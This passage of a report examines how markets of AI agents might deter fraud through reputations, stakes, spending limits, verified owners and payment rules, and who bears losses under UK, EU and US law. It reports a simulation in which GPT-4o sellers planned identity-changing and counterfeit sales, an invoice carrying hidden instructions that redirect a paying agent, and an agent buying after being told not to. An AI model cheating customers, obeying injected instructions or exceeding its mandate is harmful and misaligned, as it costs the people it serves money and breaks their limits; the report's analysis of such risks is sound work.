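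Independent checks could make up for some of the missing evidence, but the validation registry was not ready when the other two opened. Xiong and colleagues found no live version on the chains they studied. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), a developer reference page last updated in April, lists it only on test networks, where the currency has no value. According to the page, the group behind the standard was still working out how to use certificates from secure hardware. 0G Labs (2026) reports that its blockchain joined the official list in June, also with only the identity and reputation registries.

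Developers have tried validation on test networks. In the discussion thread, AgentChain's developers describe a program that would settle disputes about computing work and report the result to both the validation and reputation registries. The worker puts up a deposit, and anyone can challenge the result within a set period, normally 24 hours. If someone does, the two sides narrow down where their calculations differ. Each round cuts the disputed part to an eighth of its length, so 11 rounds are enough to find one disputed step among 4 billion. The blockchain checks only that step, and the losing side forfeits its deposit.

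This method works for a calculation that another computer can repeat exactly. It could confirm that the data seller's program had added up its sales figures correctly, but not that the sales had happened.

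## Agents that can discard a bad record: stakes, spending limits and verified owners

Honest ratings and independent checks make an agent's record more accurate, but its owner can still escape that record by re-registering the agent under a new name, which computer scientists call whitewashing. Unlike a Sybil attack, whitewashing needs only one identity at a time, so limiting how many names an owner may use at once does not stop it.

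### What free names cost honest newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed what happens when anyone can change names freely. In their game, players pair off at random each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's past actions. After every round, a fixed share of the players leaves and an equal number of newcomers replaces them.

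If players can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, and nobody gains by cheating. This fails when players can easily take new names, because a cheat can keep its extra point and return as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. The players could instead agree to end all cooperation after one act of cheating. That would remove the gain from cheating, but a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

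Cooperation survives if newcomers have to cooperate with established players, who may cheat them some of the time without losing their good standing. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make a change of name unprofitable. The average score is then about 5% lower than under full cooperation, or 14% lower if a quarter of the players leave each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. Some mistreatment of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as agents can easily change names, and the loss is greater in a market where agents come and go quickly.

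On eBay, newcomers paid their dues by receiving lower prices. In the postcard experiment, the discount was about $1.23 on a $15 lot. If a seller took $15, sent nothing and started again under a new name, it would need to make about 12 sales at that discount before it had lost the $15 it gained.

AI agents seem to think of whitewashing. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop in which GPT-4o ran both the sellers and the buyers, and asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. When ratings were the only safeguard, an average of 63.4% of sellers planned to exploit a change of identity, and all of them planned to take advantage of the end of the game. These figures are weak evidence of how often current agents would do the same, because GPT-4o is an old model and asking an agent about a trick may give it the idea.

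### A better reputation gives an agent more to steal

Every deal in Friedman and Resnick's game is the same size, so dues only have to outweigh a gain of 1 point. In a real market, a well-regarded agent handles more money than a newcomer. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when the fear of losing its reputation is enough to keep such an agent honest.

They describe a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, is how good the agent's ratings are, and the maturity, M, is how much recent evidence supports them. Together, these numbers determine v, the amount of money customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the paper's numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M. An agent with a level of 0.9 therefore handles 0.3 units if its maturity is 0.1, and 0.9 units if its maturity is 0.9.

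In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee, choosing how much effort to put in, or it can steal part of the money it holds, lose its reputation and start again. A better reputation makes honest work more valuable because it brings more fees in future, but it also makes theft more valuable because it puts more money within reach today. Which effect is stronger depends on the parameter values.

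### The stake needed for a single period

A market can discourage theft by requiring agents to post a stake, a deposit they forfeit if they steal. The simplest way to set the size of the stake is to consider one period and ignore future income. Amounts in the example below are in units of $1,000.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Money the agent handles in the period | 1 |
| θ | Share of that money it could steal | 0.8 |
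| f | Honest fee, as a share of the money handled | 0.05 |
| k | Cost of starting again after a theft | 0.1 |
| a | Cost of locking up one unit of stake for the period | 0.02 |
| s | Stake, as a share of the money handled | to be found |

Theft brings the agent (θ − s)v − k. Honest work brings it fv − asv, leaving aside the cost of doing the job well. The two are equal when

s = (θ − f − k/v) / (1 − a)

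With the example's numbers, this is 0.65 / 0.98, or about 0.663. An agent that handles $1,000 would have to lock up $663. If it stole, it would take $800, forfeit $663 and spend $100 on a fresh start, which leaves $37. If it worked honestly, it would earn a $50 fee, less $13 for having its money tied up, which also leaves $37.

An agent that handles more business must stake a larger share of it, because the cost of restarting stays the same. An agent that handles $10,000 would need to stake about 76% of it. One that handles less than $133 would need no stake, because restarting would cost it more than it could gain by stealing.

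### What future income changes

An agent that steals also gives up the fees it would have earned later. Let β be the value today of a dollar that the agent will earn next period. It is close to 1 for an agent with frequent customers and a long future, and 0 for an agent whose owner plans to shut it down tomorrow. Gatta and colleagues derive an explicit condition for the case where reputations change so slowly that an honest agent's business stays about the same. The agent steals if

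(θ − s)v − k + βW > (f − as)v / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the value of honest fees for ever. On the left is the theft, plus the discounted value W of a new identity. If a new identity attracts business of v₀, its owner can either steal and restart in every period or work honestly from then on, whichever is worth more:

W = max[(θ − s)v₀ − k, (f − as)v₀] / (1 − β)

When β is 0, the condition reduces to the one-period comparison. Suppose the agent in the same example has no stake and a new identity attracts $10 of business. If β is 0.95, honest work is worth $1,000 and theft about $710, so reputation alone keeps the agent honest. If β is 0.9, honest work is worth $500 and theft about $705, so the agent steals. A stake of about 26% would be enough to prevent the theft, less than the 66% in the one-period calculation.

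The same condition shows whether a better reputation makes an agent safer. Without a stake, each extra dollar of business adds 80 cents to the value of stealing. When β is 0.95, it adds a full dollar to the value of honesty, so temptation falls as the agent's reputation grows. When β is 0.9, it adds only 50 cents to the value of honesty, so temptation rises. In that case, the agent is honest while it handles less than about $318 and steals once it handles more. Google DeepMind's proposal to raise an agent's spending limit as its record improves could therefore turn an honest agent into a thief. With a stake, temptation rises with reputation when

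(θ − s)(1 − β) − f + as > 0

A market must also be slow to trust new names. In the example with β at 0.95, once a new identity attracts more than about $145 of business, an agent does better to steal, restart under a new name and steal again than to stay honest. This is Friedman and Resnick's result in another form, because honest newcomers have to go without business so that thieves can't regain it by restarting.

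A thief that keeps its old name can be an even greater problem. In the model, one bad rating lowers the reputation level only a little because the long record still counts. If each period's rating counts for a tenth of the level, a theft reduces a level of 0.9 to 0.81, and business falls by about 5%. Gatta and colleagues found that cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when a theft forced the agent to start again from nothing. Averaging a serious theft with hundreds of good jobs therefore reduces the penalty for the thief.

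These results come from theory and computer calculations, not data from a real market. The simple pattern of rising or falling temptation began to fail when reputations changed faster. The model also assumes that ratings are accurate and that every theft costs the agent its stake.

### What stakes cost, and whether they work

The size of the required stake depends heavily on that last assumption. If the agent forfeited its stake after only half of its thefts, the one-period calculation would require it to lock up about $1,350 for every $1,000 it handled. Few agents could afford this, and having customers pay after delivery would probably be cheaper.

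Stakes cost honest agents money even when the market catches every thief. In the example, the 66% stake takes $13 of a $50 fee. Stakes also weaken honest agents' incentive to do good work. They put in effort because better ratings bring more business, and each extra dollar of business earns them less when they must stake part of it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. A market could also reduce this cost by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that the owner has little other use for. If the cost of the stake exceeded the fee, honest work would lose money and a larger stake might encourage theft. The researchers leave that case for later work.

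Lei and colleagues tested a kind of stake in their simulated shop. A seller could make $4 on a good item sold as good, $1 on a poor item sold as poor, or $6 on a poor item sold as good. In one version, the seller could attach a warrant to an item it advertised as good by depositing $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the listing and would receive the deposit if the description was false, leaving the seller with a $2 loss on the sale. By these figures, lying under a warrant earns less than selling a good item honestly once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false listings.

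The average number of counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 when warrants were available, and buyers and sellers both earned more. Sales rose too, from 357 to about 462, perhaps because buyers took a warrant as a sign of good faith. The researchers ran each version only five times, and the results varied a lot. When they told sellers that a price war was squeezing their profits, warrants made little difference, with 8.0 counterfeit sales when warrants were available and 9.8 when they weren't.

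In the simulated shop, a $1 challenge always revealed an item's true quality. Most markets have no test that cheap and reliable. A buyer of sales figures, for example, might have to repeat the whole survey to prove them false.

### AgentValve: limiting the loss instead of perfecting the score

A market's designers can also assume that some agents will be misjudged and limit how much those agents can take. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system for open markets that does this. The system builds on the flow-based scores described earlier and closes the gap that let one agent collect a small advance payment under each of its false names.

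AgentValve treats each link of trust as a budget that payments use up. Suppose a shop trusts agent B with $9, and B trusts agent M with $2. To buy something for $2 from M, the shop must find a route of links with at least $2 available on each. The software then makes the payment and reserves $2 on every link of the route. If another of M's identities asks for $2, the software refuses, because the link from B to M has nothing left. What happens next depends on the shop's feedback:

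| Feedback from the buyer | Effect on the links |
|---|---|
| Positive | The reserved trust becomes available again, and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller worth the amount paid |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | The reserved trust becomes available again |
| Negative | The reserved trust disappears for good |

Zhang and colleagues proved that the money honest agents have at risk at any moment cannot exceed the total value of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. False identities do not increase that total, however highly they rate each other. The limit also held when the researchers ran the system with up to 10,000 false identities. The amount at risk grew 10,000-fold under a rule that based spending on the number of good ratings.

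A new seller has no incoming links, so it buys its first one. It pays a nonrefundable fee, say $20, and one of the network's founding members gives it a link worth $20. A cheat that used the link to steal $20 would only recover its fee. The fee works like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's game, except that it grows with the amount of trust the newcomer wants. As with EigenTrust, somebody has to choose the founding members, and the guarantee depends on all of them being honest.

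The protection also causes many honest payments to be refused. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026, and tried 100 payments across it. Even with fairly generous limits on the routes, only 50 went through. Of the 50 that failed, 44 did so because no combination of routes had enough trust. In a denser, invented network of 8,192 agents, every payment went through under the same limits. Refusals might be rarer in practice than in the first test, because 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data were between parties that had dealt before, and a satisfied customer has a direct link to the seller. A payment over a direct link costs roughly 4 to 21 cents in fees, about three times as much as an ordinary transfer.

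A malicious buyer can also do some damage by making a false complaint, which destroys trust along the whole route. With routes of up to ten links, the buyer could destroy as much as $9 of trust between honest agents for every $1 it had paid them. It could also tie up links by never giving feedback and reserving them again after the deadline.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the amount at risk at one moment, not the total that a cheat can take over time. If a buyer does not notice the fraud before the deadline, the link recovers and the seller can cheat again. In the shopkeeper's story, the research agent might well have rated the false sales figures positively, which would have raised the amount it could spend with the same seller next time. The limit also applies only to the payment, so it could cap the loss on a $50 table of figures but not on the 400 kettles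 the shopkeeper ordered because of it.

### Tying a name to an owner

Stakes and spending limits can work without anyone knowing who owns an agent. A market can instead verify who the owner is, so that a bad record follows the owner to the next agent. Companies call this "know your agent", after banks' know-your-customer checks. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's protocol identity, such as its number in ERC-8004, from its economic identity, the person or firm that bears the consequences. ERC-8004 provides only the protocol identity.

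Some proposals tie agents to the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into computers' numerical addresses. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry that uses digital certificates to verify agents' identities, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it would launch an open standard under that name. A user could look up who operates an agent, what it may do, and whether its code or history has changed. According to It's FOSS's *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS*, the standard would also record identities in a public log that nobody can edit.

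This is a good defence against impersonation. A travel agent can confirm that it has reached an airline's real booking system, because a fraudster cannot easily take over the airline's domain. It is a much weaker defence against whitewashing, since anyone can register another domain for a few dollars. Control of a domain identifies a business only if the domain already has a reputation or someone has checked who registered it.

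*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes adding scores issued by an authority. It is one person's draft for internet engineers to discuss, not an adopted standard. It would sort agents into three tiers. Those in the top tier have passed a check, for instance by placing a code in their domain's records, and may make payments and work with other organisations. Those in the second tier have only stated which organisation they belong to, and carry a warning. The third tier is for experiments.

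An agent can pass the check without its owner being identified. It can also reach the top tier without controlling a domain, by having its registration entered in a public log. The log proves that the registration exists and that nobody has altered it, but not who is behind it.

Hood's scores would work like credit ratings. An issuer would collect evidence about an agent and use its own formula to calculate a score from 0 to 1. It would then sign the score and the time it was issued, so that nobody could alter the score or pass off an old one as new. Several issuers could rate the same agent, and each buyer would decide which issuers to trust. Hood invites credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to take part.

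New agents would normally start with a score between 0.4 and 0.6. Hood gives 0.3 as a possible score for an agent with a poor history, so that agent would improve its score by coming back under a new name. The range is reasonable only if issuers connect a new agent to its owner's earlier ones. Otherwise, they would have to start all newcomers near the bottom, which would again penalize honest newcomers for what cheats do.

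### Privacy, exclusion and central power

Identifying every agent's owner would make misconduct easier to punish, but would also expose owners with good reasons to stay private. A patient might use an agent to compare treatments for a stigmatised disease, and a company might not want competitors to learn what its agents are buying. A record that follows an owner through every market would reveal far more than any one seller needs to know.

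Friedman and Resnick found a way around part of this conflict. An intermediary would issue each person only one pseudonym per market. Other participants could see everything the pseudonym had done there, but not who was using it. A cheat could not return to that market under a new name, and nobody could combine a person's records from different markets.

The intermediary does not need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare their method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a sheet, seals it inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet. The applicant takes out the sheet and can show a signed pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. The actual method does the same with numbers, using cryptography.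 An applicant should wait before using the pseudonym, because otherwise the intermediary could match it to the latest request.

For AI agents, the intermediary would probably issue the pseudonym to the owner and let the owner list any number of agents under it. This method keeps a cheat out of one market, but the victim still would not know whom to sue, and the cheat could start again in another. The intermediary must also be able to recognise each real person or company. People without official documents would struggle to join, and a cheat might pay somebody else to apply.

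Fees and stakes exclude people too. Friedman and Resnick consider a market where a dollar is worth 1 point to poor players but only 0.01 points to rich ones. If cheating once gains a player 1 point, only a fee of at least $100 for a new name will stop the rich from cheating and then buying another. A poor player who expects to earn 10 points over a lifetime will never pay that. Stakes would exclude poorer people in the same way, since a large company can lock up $663 for every $1,000 it handles much more easily than a student with one good agent.

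Verified ownership avoids that problem but gives power to whoever verifies the owners. An issuer that refuses to recognise an agent, or gives it a low score by mistake, could shut it out of every market that relies on that issuer. Hood recommends that issuers publish their methods but does not require it, and the formulas could remain trade secrets. Hood also concedes that the protocol cannot stop a hacked issuer from giving any score to any agent it rates. Buyers could compare several issuers, though this helps only if the issuers do not all rely on the same evidence.

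### Sold names and replaced models

Even a permanent name does not guarantee that the same owner is behind it. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, describes a hypothetical company that uses an agent to choose its suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The customer sees no change. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the Agent Name Service standard, but the problem is real whether or not one accepts Sine's remedy.

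Banning such sales, as agentbound tokens are meant to do, removes a reason for owners to stay honest on their last few jobs before leaving the market. Departing owners have no further use for a good name unless they can sell it. Friedman and Resnick cite two studies of such sales by the economist Steven Tadelis. In one, the chance to sell a name kept owners honest before they left. In the other, names passed from more skilled owners to less skilled ones, which made reputations less informative but not worthless.

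It therefore seems better to allow sales and make them public. Sine says that the Agent Name Service would let a business check whether an agent's owner or software had changed. A market could then keep the agent's ratings but count them as weaker evidence. In Gatta and colleagues' model, this would reduce M and leave F unchanged. If the market cut M to a quarter of its value, the agent would attract half as much business until it built up a record under the new owner. Someone could still get around the rule by buying the company that owns the agent, or by secretly paying its owner.

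A replaced model is harder to deal with. A translation agent might earn a good record with an expensive model, and then its owner could switch to a cheap one and keep charging the same price. A human firm can also replace its best staff, but not in a second, between two jobs. Customers may not notice the switch, just as people in Project Deal did not seem to notice when a weaker model bargained for them.

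Comparing the agent's software with its registered version would catch some replacements. But many agents send their requests to a model that runs on another company's computers, and that company can change the model while the agent's code stays the same. The comparison also doesn't show whether a change is harmful or useful. If every update erased an agent's record, no agent would have a long one, and owners would put off security fixes to protect their ratings.

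A market could reduce this problem by keeping two records. One would cover the owner's conduct, such as whether it paid refunds and described its services truthfully, and would still apply after the owner changed models. The other would cover the work quality of a single model version, so a new version would need new tests before taking on important jobs. The division would not be perfect, because some misconduct comes from the model, as when agents in BazaarBench promised the same item to more than one buyer.

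## Agent payments and the question of who answers for the loss

Verified ownership lets a market punish the owner of a dishonest agent, but punishment does not return the victim's money. Now that agents have begun to spend, banks and payment companies are among the first to face the question of who should return it, because they already have detailed rules for payments that go wrong. In a survey of 100 senior managers at UK online retailers in early 2026, 58% thought that purchases started by AI had already reached their sites, according to Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*. Many were unsure who would be liable if one went wrong. The sums are probably still small, since Fortune (2026) described adoption as relatively limited in April.

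### What the Agent Payments Protocol proves

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in. AP2 gives each party to a purchase evidence of what the user allowed, in the form of digitally signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

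A user who is present approves the finished basket and the payment directly. A user who will be away signs limits in advance, and the agent completes the purchase alone. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes this second arrangement step by step. Here it is for the shopkeeper who ended up with 400 unwanted kettles, with illustrative amounts:

1. The purchasing agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished basket. It may buy up to 500 items of kitchenware from three named suppliers, for no more than $10,000, before the end of November.
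2. A separate program, which must not use a language model, shows these limits to the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper approves them with a fingerprint, and the program signs the mandates. They name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent later chooses 400 kettles at $20 each. The supplier signs a description of the basket and its prices.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this basket and attaches the open ones.
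5. The shopkeeper's digital wallet, and sometimes the card network, checks that $8,000 is within the payment limits. The wallet then issues a token for this purchase.
6. The supplier checks the basket against the shopkeeper's limits and against the description it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
7. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

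If the supplier's software does not recognise one of the limits, it must treat that limit as violated and can ask for the user's direct approval instead.

In a dispute, anyone holding the mandates and receipts can confirm that they belong together and see what the merchant approved. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how to resolve the dispute or how long anyone must keep the records. It also does not specify how one agent could pass a mandate to another, so it does not yet cover delegation chains.

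The record also depends on how well the agent understood the request, because the agent drafts the mandates. If the shopkeeper asked for 50 items, the agent wrote 500, and the shopkeeper approved the draft without noticing, the shopkeeper would have signed evidence for the wrong number. AP2 also lets the agent's provider vouch that the user gave consent. This is simpler than using an outside issuer, but the provider may be a party to the dispute.

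Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, has the narrower purpose of helping merchants tell approved shopping agents from unknown bots. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the agent signs its request and the merchant verifies the signature with the agent's public key. According to VentureBeat, the request indicates whether the agent is there to browse or buy and whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and it can include payment details. A valid signature shows that the agent is on Visa's list and that nobody has altered the request, but it does not by itself show that the customer wanted the purchase.

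### Accurate records and an unsettled loss

Suppose a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. Luitel gives this example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) and points out that all three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction. If the agent used a login that the user approved weeks earlier, the retailer had no way to see the new restriction.

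AP2 could prevent this purchase if the retailer required a checkout mandate, because the user never signed one. It would not prevent the order for kettles, which passes every check. The shopkeeper, the supplier and the bank could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about who should pay for the loss. The AP2 documentation describes the protocol only as providing evidence that helps payment networks establish principles of liability.

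The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would also improve the evidence. Luitel reports that it would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, and would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in a form agreed with the bank. The regulation headed *Payment service provider's liability for unauthorised payment transactions* requires the bank to refund unauthorised payments. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment properly.

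Much therefore depends on where the customer set the limit. If a customer and a bank agree that an agent may spend £30 at a time and the bank lets through an £80 payment, the customer has a strong claim. If the customer gave the £30 limit only in a message to the agent, the bank never saw it and could argue that the customer consented to whatever the agent did with its access. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by RUSI, a London security think tank, identifies this as the central gap. The rules do not make clear whether a customer who sets up an agent is allowing it to pay only existing suppliers at verified account details or to choose the recipient itself.

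The customer may also have been careless. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that banks must refund unauthorised payments unless they can prove that the customer was grossly negligent with security requirements or intentionally deceptive, a test designed for people. Customers must follow the bank's terms and take reasonable steps to protect their passwords. If those terms forbid sharing a password, the bank might call giving one to an agent gross negligence. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects disputes to focus on how the rules on consent, the bank's terms and liability fit together.

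EU law is similar, because the UK regulations implemented much of the EU's 2015 payment services directive, which the EU still applies. Both systems also require strong customer authentication, meaning two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. An agent can't provide a fingerprint, so Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests giving it a token, limited in time and scope, to show that the user has already passed the check. But none of the current rules explicitly covers authentication that a person did not start.

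American consumers may be worse off. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. The limit does not apply to transfers by a person the consumer gave the card or password to, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) warns that consumers may therefore be liable for their agents' mistakes. A consumer could argue that software is not a person, but the bank could respond that the company running the software counts as one. Credit cards come under a separate law, where liability depends on whether the user of the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent with a valid login may well appear to have authority.

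### When a fraudster deceives the agent

RUSI describes a small business that lets an agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account. The owner has not clicked on anything or approved this payment.

The owner could argue that permission to pay an invoice did not include permission to obey instructions hidden inside it. If the argument succeeds, the payment was unauthorised and the bank must refund it. If it fails, the owner can try the UK's separate scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending a bank transfer. The scheme covers individuals, charities and very small businesses.

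According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the sending bank must normally refund the victim within five business days, up to £85,000. It can deduct an excess of up to £100 and recover half of the refund from the bank that received the money. If the false invoice was for £900, the owner would get at least £800, and each bank would bear half of the refund. No one would have to show that either bank was at fault.

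The scheme applies when somebody deceives a consumer into authorising a payment, but here the fraudster deceived software. RUSI finds that the rules do not clarify how the definition applies in that case. The 2023 Act behind the scheme has wider wording, referring to a payment made "subsequent to fraud or dishonesty", and lets the regulator decide which of these cases qualify. The regulator therefore seems able to include deceived agents without a new Act of Parliament, and Pinsent Masons expects that the scheme will need extending.

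The scheme would still exclude international payments, card payments and cryptocurrency. It would not cover an agent's x402 payments to strangers in a digital currency, even though fraud may be hardest to reverse in those payments.

EU law has no equally broad scheme. In November 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on new rules that will require banks to refund customers deceived by someone impersonating their bank, but a false supplier's invoice would not qualify. Eurozone banks must also warn a payer when a recipient's name and account number do not match. This warning could stop the payment to the fraudster if the agent acts on it.

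In the United States, Regulation E would not help the small business because it covers only consumers' accounts. State commercial law generally lets a bank treat a transfer as the customer's own if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on, so the business would probably bear the loss.

The result may change if the criminal did more than mislead the agent. Lawyers writing on Mondaq distinguish a legitimate agent that misread its instructions, a legitimate agent that a criminal has taken over, and a criminal's agent posing as a legitimate one. If an impostor made the payment, the customer should have a good claim that it was unauthorised, since the customer never gave the impostor permission. A payment by a hijacked agent is harder to classify because the agent's credentials are real. Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, says there is no established framework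 for dividing such a loss among the customer, the agent and the bank. The bank may not know at first which of the three cases it is dealing with.

### When a vague instruction goes badly

Suppose a consumer asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. The agent had permission to buy shoes, kept to the budget and paid a real shop. The payment would almost certainly count as authorised in the UK, the EU and the US. The UK fraud scheme excludes disputes with legitimate suppliers, and in the US, Regulation E does not protect a consumer from a poor choice.

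Consumer law can help where payment law does not. The UK's competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases by AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Consumers in the UK and the EU can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so the buyer could return the shoes. The United States has no general federal right of this kind, so a buyer there depends on the shop's returns policy.

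One exception to the right to cancel affects an example in AP2's documentation. A user asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A merchant can check the price automatically, but "near" could mean the third row or the thirtieth. If the agent chooses badly, the user cannot cancel, because the right does not cover tickets for a particular date. AP2 lets a merchant ask the user to confirm when it is unsure whether it can meet the request, which would prevent the problem if the merchant asked.

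*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, gives harder examples, such as an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice because it misread an update. The payment may satisfy every technical control, but few customers would say they had agreed to pay twice. Ashfords suggests asking whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority. That seems a better test than whether the software accepted the payment, but it is less predictable, and somebody has to decide each case. In a July 2026 consultation, the UK government asked whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for agents.

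### The shopkeeper's claims, one link at a time

The shopkeeper would not get the $8,000 back under payment rules, because the shopkeeper authorised the purchase and the supplier delivered exactly what the agent ordered. If the shopkeeper sells all the kettles for $5 each, the loss is $6,000, and any claim for it has to rest on the general law.

The law of agency covers people and companies that act for others. An AI agent is not a legal person, so courts will probably treat it as the shopkeeper's tool and hold the shopkeeper to the order. Most American states have also adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed its actions. The supplier had no reason to doubt the order, so it is entitled to payment.

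Claims then depend on who has a contract with whom. The shopkeeper may have a contract with the research company, whose agent recommended the kettle. The research company has one with the data seller, but the shopkeeper does not. A fraud claim doesn't need a contract, but the shopkeeper would have to find the seller's owner and prove that the owner knew the figures were false. The table compares the other parties, assuming that the shopkeeper also has a contract with the purchasing agent's provider.

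| Party | Contract | Negligence | Product law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | Must pay the kettle supplier | May share the blame for setting loose limits | Not the producer |
| Agent's provider | Liable if it broke a promise, often up to a cap in its terms | Possible if it tested the agent carelessly | Unlikely to cover a shop's financial loss |
| Model developer | Often has no contract with the shopkeeper | Difficult without a direct relationship | Unlikely to cover a shop's financial loss |
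| Platform, if there was one | Depends on what checks it promised | Possible if it ignored earlier complaints about the seller | Unlikely, for the same reason |

Negligence claims are difficult because English and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. They make exceptions, for example when a business gives advice that it knows a particular customer will rely on. The research company fits this exception much better than the model developer, which may never have heard of the shopkeeper.

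Product liability law is even less useful here. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a shop left with unsold kettles can't claim under it. A patient injured because an agent ordered the wrong medicine would have a much stronger claim.

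California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So the research company could not defend itself by saying that its agent had picked the data seller without human involvement. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own misleading answer to a customer.

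AB 316 stops the parties from blaming the software, but it does not make the research company pay. The company may still argue that it did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was more at fault.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose the data seller was honest too, and its figures were wrong because one shop had counted returned kettles as new sales. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He was writing about government officials, but delegation chains have the same problem. This problem differs from diffusion of responsibility among agents because here everybody may have taken reasonable care.

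American courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. If one sales table in 200 contains an error this serious, and each error costs a customer $6,000, the expected loss is $30 a table. The research company would therefore not be careless to skip an independent survey that costs $100. The purchasing agent's provider and the shopkeeper could make the same calculation, so one customer in 200 would still lose $6,000 without anyone having broken a duty.

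When nobody is at fault, the loss normally stays with whoever suffered it, in this case the shopkeeper. Contracts could assign it to someone else, but Ashfords warns that each company may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, leaving the user with contracts that each place responsibility on another party. Google DeepMind's proposed liability firebreaks are meant to prevent this.

### Four places to put the loss

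The simplest rule is that the principal pays. The principal chooses the agent, sets its limits and benefits from its work, so this rule rewards careful instructions and needs no new institution. Lukka (2026) reports in *BFSI Summit* that Nirav Kamdar of Amazon Pay accepts part of this argument. Kamdar would hold customers responsible if they failed to put suitable safeguards in the mandate, but would hold the regulated company behind the agent responsible if the agent went outside a clear mandate. The objection to making the principal pay for every loss is that principals can't inspect or repair the model. Some will not even notice a bad result, like the participants in Project Deal whose weaker agents got them worse prices.

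A provider can test the agent, fix it and spread the cost of its errors over all its customers. Suppose one purchase in 2,000 goes wrong and costs $60. Covering every error would add 3 cents to each purchase, which most people would be happy to pay. American Express has promised similar protection in the future, covering eligible customers for charges caused by a registered agent's error, provided that the agent sent it the customer's authenticated intent. The promise has conditions still to come, and it depends on a record that shows the error.

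The same error rate is more expensive when an agent manages a company's cash. If the average mistake costs $50,000, it adds $25 to every payment. Providers might withdraw from this work, or only the largest might be able to afford it. Customers who never bear a loss also have less reason to give clear instructions. Freshfields says banks' total exposure could be large if regulators copied the UK fraud scheme for agents, and suggests that banks use contracts to share losses with agent developers.

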